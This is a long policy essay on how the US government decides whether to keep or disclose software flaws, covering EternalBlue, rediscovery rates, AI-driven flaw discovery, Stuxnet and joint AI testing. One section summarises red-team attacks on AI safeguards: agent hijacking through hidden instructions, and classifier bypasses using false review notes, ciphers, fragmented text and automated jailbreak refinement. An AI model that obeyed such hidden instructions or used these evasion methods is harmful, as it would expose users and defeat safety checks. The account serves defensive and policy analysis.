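The best-known failure began with a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The NSA wrote an exploit for it, EternalBlue, that could take over another computer without that computer's user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some officials had worried about what would happen if others obtained it.

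After learning that someone had stolen its tools, including this exploit, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which the White House later called the most destructive cyberattack in history. The security company Flashpoint (2017) considered the two attacks particularly memorable for how destructively they spread. The White House published the new VEP charter that November, amid concern about the lost tools, according to The Washington Times (2017).

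Both sides of the argument can cite this case. A patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so many victims could have protected themselves. But the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing exclusive control of it. If the agency had reported it five years earlier, far more machines would probably have had the fix by 2017.

WannaCry's makers took a finished exploit from the internet, and there is no evidence that they found the flaw themselves. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, probably after observing an NSA attack. The government can therefore lose its exclusive knowledge of a flaw through theft or by using it, even if nobody else would have found the flaw independently.

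### The odds that someone else finds it

The rediscovery rate is the chance per year that another party finds a flaw that an agency is keeping. Call it *p*. The flaw stays exclusive for one year with probability 1 − *p*. If every year carries the same independent risk, it stays exclusive for *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The chance that someone else finds it within *T* years is therefore

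1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

Researchers published two quite different estimates of *p* in 2017. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept, and put *p* at about 5.7%. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software such as the Chrome browser and Android. They estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of these flaws within a year.

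| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance within five years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | about 12 years |
| 20% (top of Herr, Schneier and Morris's range) | 67% | about 3 years |
| 50% (illustration only) | 97% | 1 year |

The risk also grows with the number of flaws an agency keeps. If discoveries are independent, an agency that keeps ten flaws for a year has a 44% chance that someone else finds at least one of them at RAND's rate, and an 89% chance at a yearly rate of 20%.

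The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's exploits came from professionals who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and those flaws typically survived for about seven years. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported to software makers. Many were in products where large numbers of researchers were seeking the same rewards, which leads to more duplicate finds.

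RAND's rediscovery rate is likely to be too low, because RAND compared its private collection with public information and so could not count a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues saw only flaws that somebody had chosen to report, and a spy agency's best flaws may be much harder to find.

Applying the 20% annual rate to all five years is also doubtful, because an average can hide large differences between flaws. Suppose half of all flaws are so obscure that nobody will ever find them again, while each of the others has a 40% chance of being found again each year. The average in the first year is 20%, but over five years only 46% of the flaws get a second finder, well below the 67% in the table, because most of the easier ones are found early and the obscure ones never are. An agency that could tell which of its flaws were obscure could keep those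 at little risk, though Moussouris's doubts about measuring risk apply here too.

The formula leaves out theft and capture. If those add a separate 2% risk each year, then at RAND's rate the chance of losing exclusive control within five years rises from 25% to about 33%.

### What AI does to the rate

AI should raise *p* because it makes searching for flaws cheaper. According to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, an AI tool that Microsoft tested on Linux took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. At that price, many more people can search code that only well-funded teams used to study.

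Flaws found by AI may also be easier than average for others to find, because companies train their models on similar material and an attacker can point a similar model at the same code. A flaw that took a human expert months of unusual insight to find might stay secret for years, but if a CAISI evaluator's model finds a router flaw in an afternoon, another laboratory's next model may well find it too. An agency might still have an advantage with a flaw that only a restricted model can find, until comparable models become widely available.

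Two companies recently found the same serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites, within months of each other. The security company Calif found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz found it independently, along with a second flaw (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). One case can't establish a rate, but an agency that had found either flaw last summer and kept it secret would have had little time to use it.

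Another company, Xint, reported in Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) that it had reproduced flaws Mythos found in FreeBSD and FFmpeg, and had found 12 more zero-days in the same software. This is weaker evidence, because Xint sells flaw discovery and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding it for the first time.

The second finder of a kept flaw may be a defender who reports it, which leads to a patch and costs the agency its tool, or a criminal who uses it to harm the public. A higher *p* weakens the case for keeping flaws because the agency has less time to use each one and an attack is more likely while the flaw stays secret.

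An agency could reply that AI also makes any single flaw less important. If a product contains thousands of flaws, fixing one hardly slows down an attacker who can quickly find another. This argument has some merit today, but it also weakens Joyce's case for keeping the flaw, since the agency can find another one too. The argument will also become weaker if defenders patch flaws faster than programmers introduce them, because the easily found flaws will run out and each remaining one will matter more.

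### What attackers have done so far

Discoveries of software flaws rose much more than attacks did in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but it recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, already more than the 127 in all of 2025.

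Most of the growth seems to come from flaws that were already public, which security researchers call n-days. Attackers can give an AI model a patch and ask what it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement. Disclosing a flaw exposes users who haven't installed the patch to this risk, even when disclosure is the right decision.

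Zero-days matter more for the VEP, because every flaw kept secret is a zero-day. Attackers used an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. The August figure was 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), but one month could easily be a fluke. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered two explanations for the modest average. AI models might not yet be good at finding important new flaws, or states and brokers might be finding many of them and keeping quiet, which he thought less likely. The results from Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol count against the first explanation, though defenders may have had the better models so far.

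Criminals have started using AI to find and exploit software flaws. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that in May, Google described the first publicly documented zero-day exploit that attackers had built with AI help, which bypassed two-factor authentication in a system administration tool. In November, Google reported what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes how the system compared software before and after patches to see what had changed. That method finds n-days, which are flaws that already have patches, so it poses little direct threat to a flaw that nobody has patched.

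VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, examined 1,061 that AI had helped to find. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing, only 126 had been published in the public catalog of flaws, and attackers had used one. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders than attackers.

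His conclusion is reasonable for flaws that defenders report. But neither company can measure *p* for flaws that a government keeps, because those flaws aren't in the catalog and a foreign service that finds one will try hard to hide its use. The figures also undercount the flaws AI discovers, because the catalog has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own flaws without adding an entry.

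### Shorter secrets

Professional security researchers are acting as though *p* has risen. They usually give a software maker a fixed period to fix a flaw before they publish it, and some are shortening that period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, has long allowed 90 days. It will allow 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest.

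Both gave rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic reported "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Neither has published a rediscovery rate. A flaw has a 10% chance of rediscovery within 90 days if *p* is about 35% a year, compared with about 1.4% at RAND's rate.

Some researchers object that shorter deadlines will exhaust software maintainers. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, expects some to burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. But her team's reports are probably clearer than most, and maintainers elsewhere have a large backlog.

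The VEP looks slow by comparison, because once the board has decided to keep a flaw, it doesn't have to review that decision for a year unless someone discovers an attack. If 90 days is now too long to assume that a flaw will stay private, a year between reviews is much too long.

Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI will find so many flaws that the United States must change its process for keeping them for offensive operations. Their view carries some weight because Daniel publicly defended the process when he worked for Obama. The arithmetic supports at least a much shorter review period. It would also make sense to treat flaws found by AI as likely to be rediscovered unless the agency can show otherwise. But a board that meets monthly and debates flaws one at a time could not handle thousands of them, so any replacement would need a default rule for most cases. Disclosure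 is the obvious default, since an agency with good models can find new flaws to replace those it discloses.

### Gold Eagle

The June executive order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to which AI developers and infrastructure operators can voluntarily report flaws that AI has found. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) manage it together, according to Mondaq. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps decide what to fix first. It then discloses the flaws to the software's makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for this purpose.

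Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government has promised too much, though they see some value in help deciding which patches matter most.

It is unsettled whether the government can keep a reported flaw for use in operations. Everything in Mondaq's account of Gold Eagle points toward disclosure, and withholding a flaw would defeat Gold Eagle's purpose, but the account includes no rule against doing so. The VEP charter applies whenever the government learns of a flaw the maker doesn't know about, and on its face that includes a flaw an AI company has just reported. The Department of War, which contains both the NSA and Cyber Command, is one of the managers.

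A more likely problem is that an agency exploits a flaw after the maker has been told but before the patch is out. Suppose Gold Eagle receives a router flaw on Monday and tells the maker on Friday, and the patch comes out six weeks later. The VEP stops applying on Friday, because the maker then knows about the flaw. Cyber Command could exploit it for those six weeks without asking the board, unless some other rule prevented it. The harm would be limited because a patch is coming, but this would still be diversion. OpenAI's plan for critical flaws creates a similar period, since it brings in government before the patch is out. Zorz reports that OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House, CISA and foreign partners at that stage about the PHP flaws. The NSA responded as a defensive partner should, by issuing a public warning.

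CISA's 2020 template for federal agencies' disclosure policies commits them to using outsiders' reports about agency systems for defensive purposes only. The government could close this gap by making the same commitment for Gold Eagle. Until it does, a company that wants to prevent a flaw from being kept should report it to the maker at the same time or earlier.

### Weaknesses in AI models

The VEP charter was written for software that its maker can patch. It is much less clear whether the charter covers ways to defeat an AI model's safeguards.

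Some cases are easy. AI companies run their models with ordinary software, and a flaw that lets a stranger take over the server is an ordinary vulnerability. Google counted 212 disclosed flaws in such software in 2026. It also counted hundreds more in the programs that coordinate AI agents, where an attacker can sometimes run code by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. That weakness lets an outsider control someone else's system, so it fits the charter's purpose well.

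A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, is harder to classify. The model's safeguards have failed, and a jailbreak that works on a widely used model could help many people do harm. This favors treating it as a vulnerability, as Senator Warner's draft bill would. But the attacker hasn't broken into anything or seen anyone else's data. The charter also excludes misuse of a product's available features, and a government lawyer could argue that typing an unusual request into a chatbot counts as such misuse.

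The definition of "publicly known" creates another difficulty. Every developer knows that people can jailbreak its models. If that general knowledge makes every jailbreak publicly known, none would qualify for review. If each new technique counts separately, the board might face thousands of them, many of which would stop working at the next model update.

Agencies seldom face this choice in joint testing, because the evaluators normally tell the developer what they find. The choice matters when an agency finds an attack technique by itself. The NSA might want to keep a technique that works on many models for use against a foreign military's AI system, even though American hospitals and banks could be running models with the same weakness. The government created the VEP to handle this kind of conflict, but an agency could plausibly decide that the charter doesn't require it to tell the board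 about the technique.

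## Stuxnet and the laboratory tests that preceded it

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the closest precedent for the passage premise. In 2008, the year before the worm's best-known version appeared, an American government laboratory tested Siemens control equipment as part of a program to protect US infrastructure. Natanz also used Siemens controllers. If the laboratory's findings reached the people who built the worm, defensive testing helped make a weapon. Both the tests and the attack certainly happened, but the evidence connecting them is weak, and a discovery in 2013 weakened it further.

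### How the worm worked

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz had thousands of them, linked in groups of 164 called cascades. Frequency converters set the speed of the motors, and Siemens controllers (small industrial computers) sent the converters commands. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) write that the control system had no internet connection, so the worm would have had to arrive on a removable drive. All three worked at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a private group in Washington that studies nuclear programs.

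Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers, using Siemens software called Step 7. On such a computer, Stuxnet checked which equipment the controllers ran and did damage only if the equipment matched a particular arrangement. Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* describes how the worm then put its own code on the controllers and hid the change. The code sent commands to raise the motors' frequency from its normal level of about 1,064 hertz toward 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminum rotors fly apart. About 27 days later it sent commands to lower the frequency toward 2 hertz for 50 minutes, but Albright and colleagues thought the motors might slow too gradually to lose even 200 hertz in that time. During the attacks the worm replayed recordings of normal readings, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

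American and Israeli officials refused to discuss Stuxnet when it became public, but journalists have since traced it to a joint operation called Olympic Games. Drawing on their books, Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, lists the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Unit 8200 among the participants, but warns that the story rests on "opaque and selectively available sources". If those accounts are right, the laboratory's findings had an offensive user within the same government.

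### What happened in Idaho

The Idaho National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, tested the Siemens equipment for the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to find weaknesses in the systems that run American chemical plants, power grids and waterworks. Marty Edwards of the laboratory and Todd Stauffer of Siemens presented the plan for the tests at a Siemens customer conference (*Control System Security Assessments*, 2008).

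Siemens had asked for the tests. It supplied PCS 7, a complete system for running an industrial plant, and planned to ship one from Germany to Idaho. The company wanted to improve the product, help customers comply with new federal rules and learn how attackers work. It also valued the laboratory's experience with Aurora, a 2007 experiment that was the first to show computer commands alone could destroy industrial equipment, according to the public radio station KAZU (2011).

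The seven test goals resembled an attacker's plan. One was to change a controller's configuration undetected from the engineering station, the computer staff use to program the controllers. Stuxnet later did much the same at Natanz. The wider program developed scenarios that combined software flaws with attack methods "to achieve maximum consequence".

In January 2011 *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), a New York Times article, suggested a connection, saying the partnership had given the laboratory "the chance to identify well-hidden holes" that Stuxnet exploited a year later. Unnamed sources supported its claims that Israel had tried the worm on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear complex, and that the Americans and Israelis had some help, "knowing or unknowing", from the Germans and the British. But the article quotes nobody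 as saying that Idaho's findings reached the worm's designers. The reporters seem to have inferred this from the timing and the shared equipment.

They also quoted a line from the conference slides, "Goal is for attacker to gain control", as if it described known vulnerabilities, but it describes what a test will attempt. The laboratory planned to start testing on July 1, 2008 and deliver its final report in mid-November, so slides shown in July could contain few results. Joe Weiss, a specialist in control-system security, made a similar mistake in Control Global's *Are National Lab security assessments complete?* (2011), where he listed three of the test goals as critical vulnerabilities the laboratory had found.

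Siemens told the Times that the tests were part of routine efforts to secure its products. The laboratory confirmed the partnership, called it one of many with manufacturers, and argued that the presentation did not detail flaws an attacker could exploit. It would not comment on its classified missions. The claim about other partnerships is credible, since Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008) covers 16 assessments between 2003 and 2007. The refusal to discuss classified work is not evidence either way, because the laboratory would presumably have refused whether or not it had passed anything on.

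Weiss learned from Mike Assante, a control-system security expert, that the laboratory usually signed a nondisclosure agreement with the manufacturer and negotiated the scope of the tests. Such agreements keep findings from the public and from competitors. No published document shows whether the 2008 agreement also barred the laboratory from briefing an intelligence agency, and the VEP did not yet exist.

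### Could the attackers have managed without the tests?

The tests mattered only if the laboratory learned something the designers needed and someone passed it on before the designers learned it elsewhere. The Times reporters could reasonably think the dates allowed this, because the earliest version of Stuxnet then known came from June 2009.

Two years later, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec identified an older version, which they described in *Stuxnet 0.5*. Someone had submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version closed valves to disrupt the flow of uranium gas and did not change the centrifuges' speed. But it already replayed false readings and used the same technique as later versions to slip code onto Siemens controllers through Step 7.

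| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | Someone registers a control server for the early version |
| November 2007 | A copy of the early version reaches the scanning service |
| April 2008 | Someone posts a built-in Siemens password on an online forum |
| July 1 to September 15, 2008 | Scheduled period of the Idaho tests |
| November 15, 2008 | Due date of the final report to Siemens |
| June 22, 2009 | Date on the main program of the first known version that attacked centrifuge speeds |

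McDonald and colleagues list eight flaws that the various versions of Stuxnet used, six in Windows and two in Siemens software. One of the Siemens flaws let the worm run its own code when an engineer opened an infected Step 7 project. The early version depended on that flaw, so the designers knew about it at least seven months before the Idaho tests began. The other was the built-in password, which the later versions used to get into Siemens databases. It had been on the internet since April 2008, according to Prowell's timeline in *Enabling Insecurity* (2013). The designers therefore didn't need the Idaho tests to find either flaw.

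The tests could still have helped in less visible ways. The later versions used largely different code, perhaps from different developers, and someone who had spent a summer attacking a full Siemens system could have told whoever wrote it which methods worked. The timing argument would also be weaker if the Idaho laboratory had examined Siemens equipment earlier. Weiss dates its work on Siemens controllers to 2007, though that date conflicts with the published schedule.

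But other people found flaws in Siemens controllers without the laboratory's help. Ralph Langner, who ran a security company with five employees in Hamburg, demonstrated an easily exploited flaw at a conference in 2009. Dillon Beresford, another outside researcher, had found more by 2011. Weiss complained that neither man's findings appeared in the laboratory's 2010 report on common weaknesses. Dark Reading's *Iranian Official Claims Siemens Partially Responsible For Stuxnet* pointed out that whoever designed the worm could also have bought the same equipment and practiced on it.

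Learning the details of the Natanz plant was harder. Albright and colleagues noted that Stuxnet's designers would have needed to know which frequency converters the plant used, and that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited regularly, did not know this. Tests of a standard Siemens system in Idaho could not have provided this information, so it must have come from spying or from someone with access to the plant.

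The difference premise therefore looks weak in this case. Idaho's findings may have reached the designers, but they probably saved them little work.

### How much damage it did

Albright and colleagues estimated from the IAEA's quarterly reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The reports give the number of cascades in operation but not the reason any have stopped. In one section of the plant, centrifuges in 11 of 18 cascades were disconnected by early 2010.

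Natanz had at most 8,692 centrifuges installed at the time, and officials close to the IAEA thought that up to 10% of them, or about 870, might normally fail in a year. Iran seems to have lost more than that within a few months. Broad and colleagues also reported that part of the worm's code appeared to send commands to 984 linked machines, which is exactly six cascades, and that inspectors found in late 2009 that Iran had taken the same number out of service.

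Neither clue proves that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that the worm attacked, and they thought poor manufacturing might explain some of the failures. The speed the motors reached is also uncertain. The worm raised the frequency by about 0.35 hertz a second for 15 minutes, or roughly 317 hertz in total, which would take a motor from 1,064 hertz to 1,381. That is just short of the 1,410 hertz that would certainly destroy it, though vibration could break the rotor before that.

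American officials claimed that the attack set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. The officials had reason to want the attack to look successful, and outsiders cannot check how they arrived at the figure. Sanctions were also delaying Iran's program at the time, so the attack's own effect is hard to isolate.

Barzashka (2013), who also used IAEA data, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* and argued that the worm may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she reasoned that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and that Iran had since installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

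Production figures support part of her case. Natanz made low-enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010, even as it was losing centrifuges. Iran's stockpile rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The program kept growing, but we can't tell from these figures how fast it would have grown without the worm.

In a 2011 draft report quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), ISIS judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. This conclusion fits both sets of facts. The benefit was modest for an operation that took years to prepare, which is relevant to proposals to sabotage rival AI projects.

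### What it cost

According to Wikipedia, a programming error in an update let the worm spread beyond Natanz, first to an engineer's computer and then to the internet. By September 2010 it had infected more than 10,000 ordinary computers and 24 with Siemens automation software, according to figures that Siemens (2021) later reproduced. Siemens knew of no damaged plants at that point, so the designers' checks on the target seem to have prevented much worse harm, although the owners of infected computers still had to clean them.

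Anyone who obtained a copy of Stuxnet could also study it. Langner told the Times that the worm was "like a playbook" from which others could build something similar. Years later, intruders attacked Triconex safety systems, which shut a plant down when something goes wrong. Weiss saw a similar approach in the two attacks, as described in Control Global's *Similarities between Stuxnet and the Triconex cyber attack* (2018), though the resemblance doesn't prove that the intruders copied Stuxnet.

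Others knew about some of the Windows flaws before the worm escaped. Prowell's timeline shows that criminal software was using one of them in November 2008, more than a year before the version of Stuxnet that relied on it. A hacker magazine described another in April 2009. The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, nevertheless counted four zero-days in the worm.

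The greatest harm from Stuxnet may have been Iran's response. Aanonsen cites scholars who claim that offensive hacking became a priority for the Iranian security services after Stuxnet, and recounts that in 2012 Iran released a program designed to destroy data. Iran had other reasons to build up its offensive hacking, so it is hard to estimate how much of the buildup Stuxnet caused.

Siemens kept working with Idaho National Laboratory despite the suspicion about the laboratory and an Iranian official's public blaming of the company. The laboratory's *Siemens-INL SCADA System Assessments* (2013) describes tests of two Siemens systems that it completed that year. The laboratory also analyzed Stuxnet to help defenders, according to International Business Times' *Idaho laboratory analyzed Stuxnet computer virus*.

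### Conditions for diversion

The arrangement gave someone the opportunity to pass on Idaho's findings, whether or not anyone did. Several conditions created that opportunity or would have made it worth taking, and an AI developer can check for each before agreeing to joint tests.

- Natanz and American factories used the same make of equipment, so a flaw in one was a flaw in the other. In AI testing, the equivalent is a model, or software the model has searched for flaws, that a foreign target also uses.
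- The testers pursued an attacker's goals, because that was the only way to find out what an attacker could do. Tests of a model's hacking ability have the same feature.
- Another part of the same government was preparing an attack on that equipment. A developer usually can't know this, so it has to consider which agencies could receive the results.
- The known confidentiality terms restricted publication, and no published term restricted use by other agencies. A purpose limit in an AI testing agreement would address this directly.
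- Flaws stayed open for years. Every known version of Stuxnet, from 2007 to 2010, used the same flaw in Step 7. The opportunity is much smaller if the developer or software maker can fix a problem within days.
- The attackers needed to lack the knowledge already, which was probably not true of Idaho's findings. It is more likely to be true of an unreleased AI model with its safeguards off.
- No outsider could check who had received the findings. Siemens itself may not have known, and a developer would be in the same position without access logs or an independent auditor.

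## What government testing institutes have given defenders

Joint tests of AI models meet several of the conditions that created the opportunity in Idaho, but the tests with published results mostly led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. Anthropic also built a filter for nuclear-weapons questions with help from the Energy Department, and it could hardly have built the filter alone.

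### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for a user, for instance by visiting websites and filling in forms. CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. The team found two new but ordinary software flaws, which it at first thought useless because of the product's other protections.

The attack got past those protections with agent hijacking, which relies on instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The full chain could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. It worked about half the time, which is enough for a criminal who can try many users. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI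 to build more secure AI* (2025).

Nothing in that account suggests CAISI needed secret information. It contributed people who understood both conventional hacking and the weaknesses of AI agents, and OpenAI could in principle have hired people with the same skills. NIST confirms the work led to concrete security improvements. But the company and the agency both have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, and nobody knows how soon someone else would have found the flaws.

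### Filters against misuse

From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met roughly every week.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. A few configuration errors had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

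OpenAI gave the testers help that an attacker would not get. It provided a model with some guardrails removed, let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The number of reports therefore overstates how exposed the public product was. Results from late in the testing are more useful. By then, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers developed them, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one.

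Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its defense against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that worked:

- Testers added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and the classifier let it through. Anthropic patched this.
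- They disguised requests with ciphers or swapped characters, and Anthropic improved its detection.
- They broke harmful text into fragments that looked harmless in a longer passage.
- They encoded harmful exchanges in a way that exposed a general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.
- They built an automated system that starts with a weak jailbreak and keeps improving it. It produced an effective universal jailbreak.

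Anthropic credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, but it doesn't say which of these findings depended on that expertise. Most look like work a strong private team could do. The institutes' advantage may be that they test systems from several competing companies, so they can take a technique that worked on one system and try it on another, if their agreements allow it.

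### The nuclear classifier

The case for government help is much stronger for nuclear weapons, because the law keeps the relevant knowledge secret. A company can't easily judge whether its model reveals weapons secrets that its own staff aren't allowed to know. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has that knowledge.

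NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it, and the team used it to build a classifier.

The NNSA couldn't release its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these using example prompts from the NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

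In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures reveal the mix of prompts. If *h* is the harmful share, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful prompts are far rarer in real traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that one in 1,000 nuclear-related conversations is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 such conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 999 false alarms.

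The test was too small to rule out the possibility that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 81 were harmless, and a classifier with that error rate would have a 44% chance of flagging none of them.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately alarming, so they were presumably easier to spot than a careful proliferator's would be.

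This partnership carries little risk of diversion, because the valuable information went from the government to the company and the Energy Department already knows how to build nuclear weapons. Its result is also the only one of these that clearly depended on classified knowledge. The company accounts don't credit the NSA with a part in any of them.

### How the American remit changed

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release so that it could study their capabilities and risks and ways to reduce those risks. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, did not mention national security.

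National security became central to the institute's work within three months, while Joe Biden was still president. In an October memorandum, the White House (2024) told the institute to lead unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The NSA and the NNSA were to build classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks.

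The memorandum kept safety testing separate from the government's own use of AI. The institute was not to evaluate models for national-security use; the agencies that wanted to use them were to do that. But the institute was to share its test results with other agencies "as appropriate", and the testing provisions did not limit how those agencies could use the results.

In November the NSA and the Defense Department gained a regular role in the work through the TRAINS task force, which the institute chairs. According to NIST, the task force's subjects included "conventional military capabilities" as well as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. By May 2026 its members came from more than ten agencies.

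Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* expanded its duties to include assessing foreign AI systems and international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

A month later, the Trump administration's national AI strategy proposed more work for CAISI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the strategy, recommends that the center study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions and work with the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects. The strategy also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of their frontier models, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

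| Subject | October 2024 memorandum | 2025 statement and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named as the main examples |
| Models acting on their own or automating AI development | Named | Not named as a testing priority |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | Named, where appropriate | Privacy and discrimination not named; censorship by Chinese models named |
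| Foreign AI systems and competition | Not among the testing tasks | Named repeatedly |
| Helping agencies evaluate AI for their own use | National-security use left to the agencies | CAISI to publish guidance |

The comparison covers what presidents and their officials asked for, which may differ from what the staff did. The 2025 list of risks begins with "such as", so it doesn't forbid tests of autonomy. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety at CAISI in July 2026. Bias also remained a topic elsewhere in NIST. The agency dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in 2026, but one of the six new task groups covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

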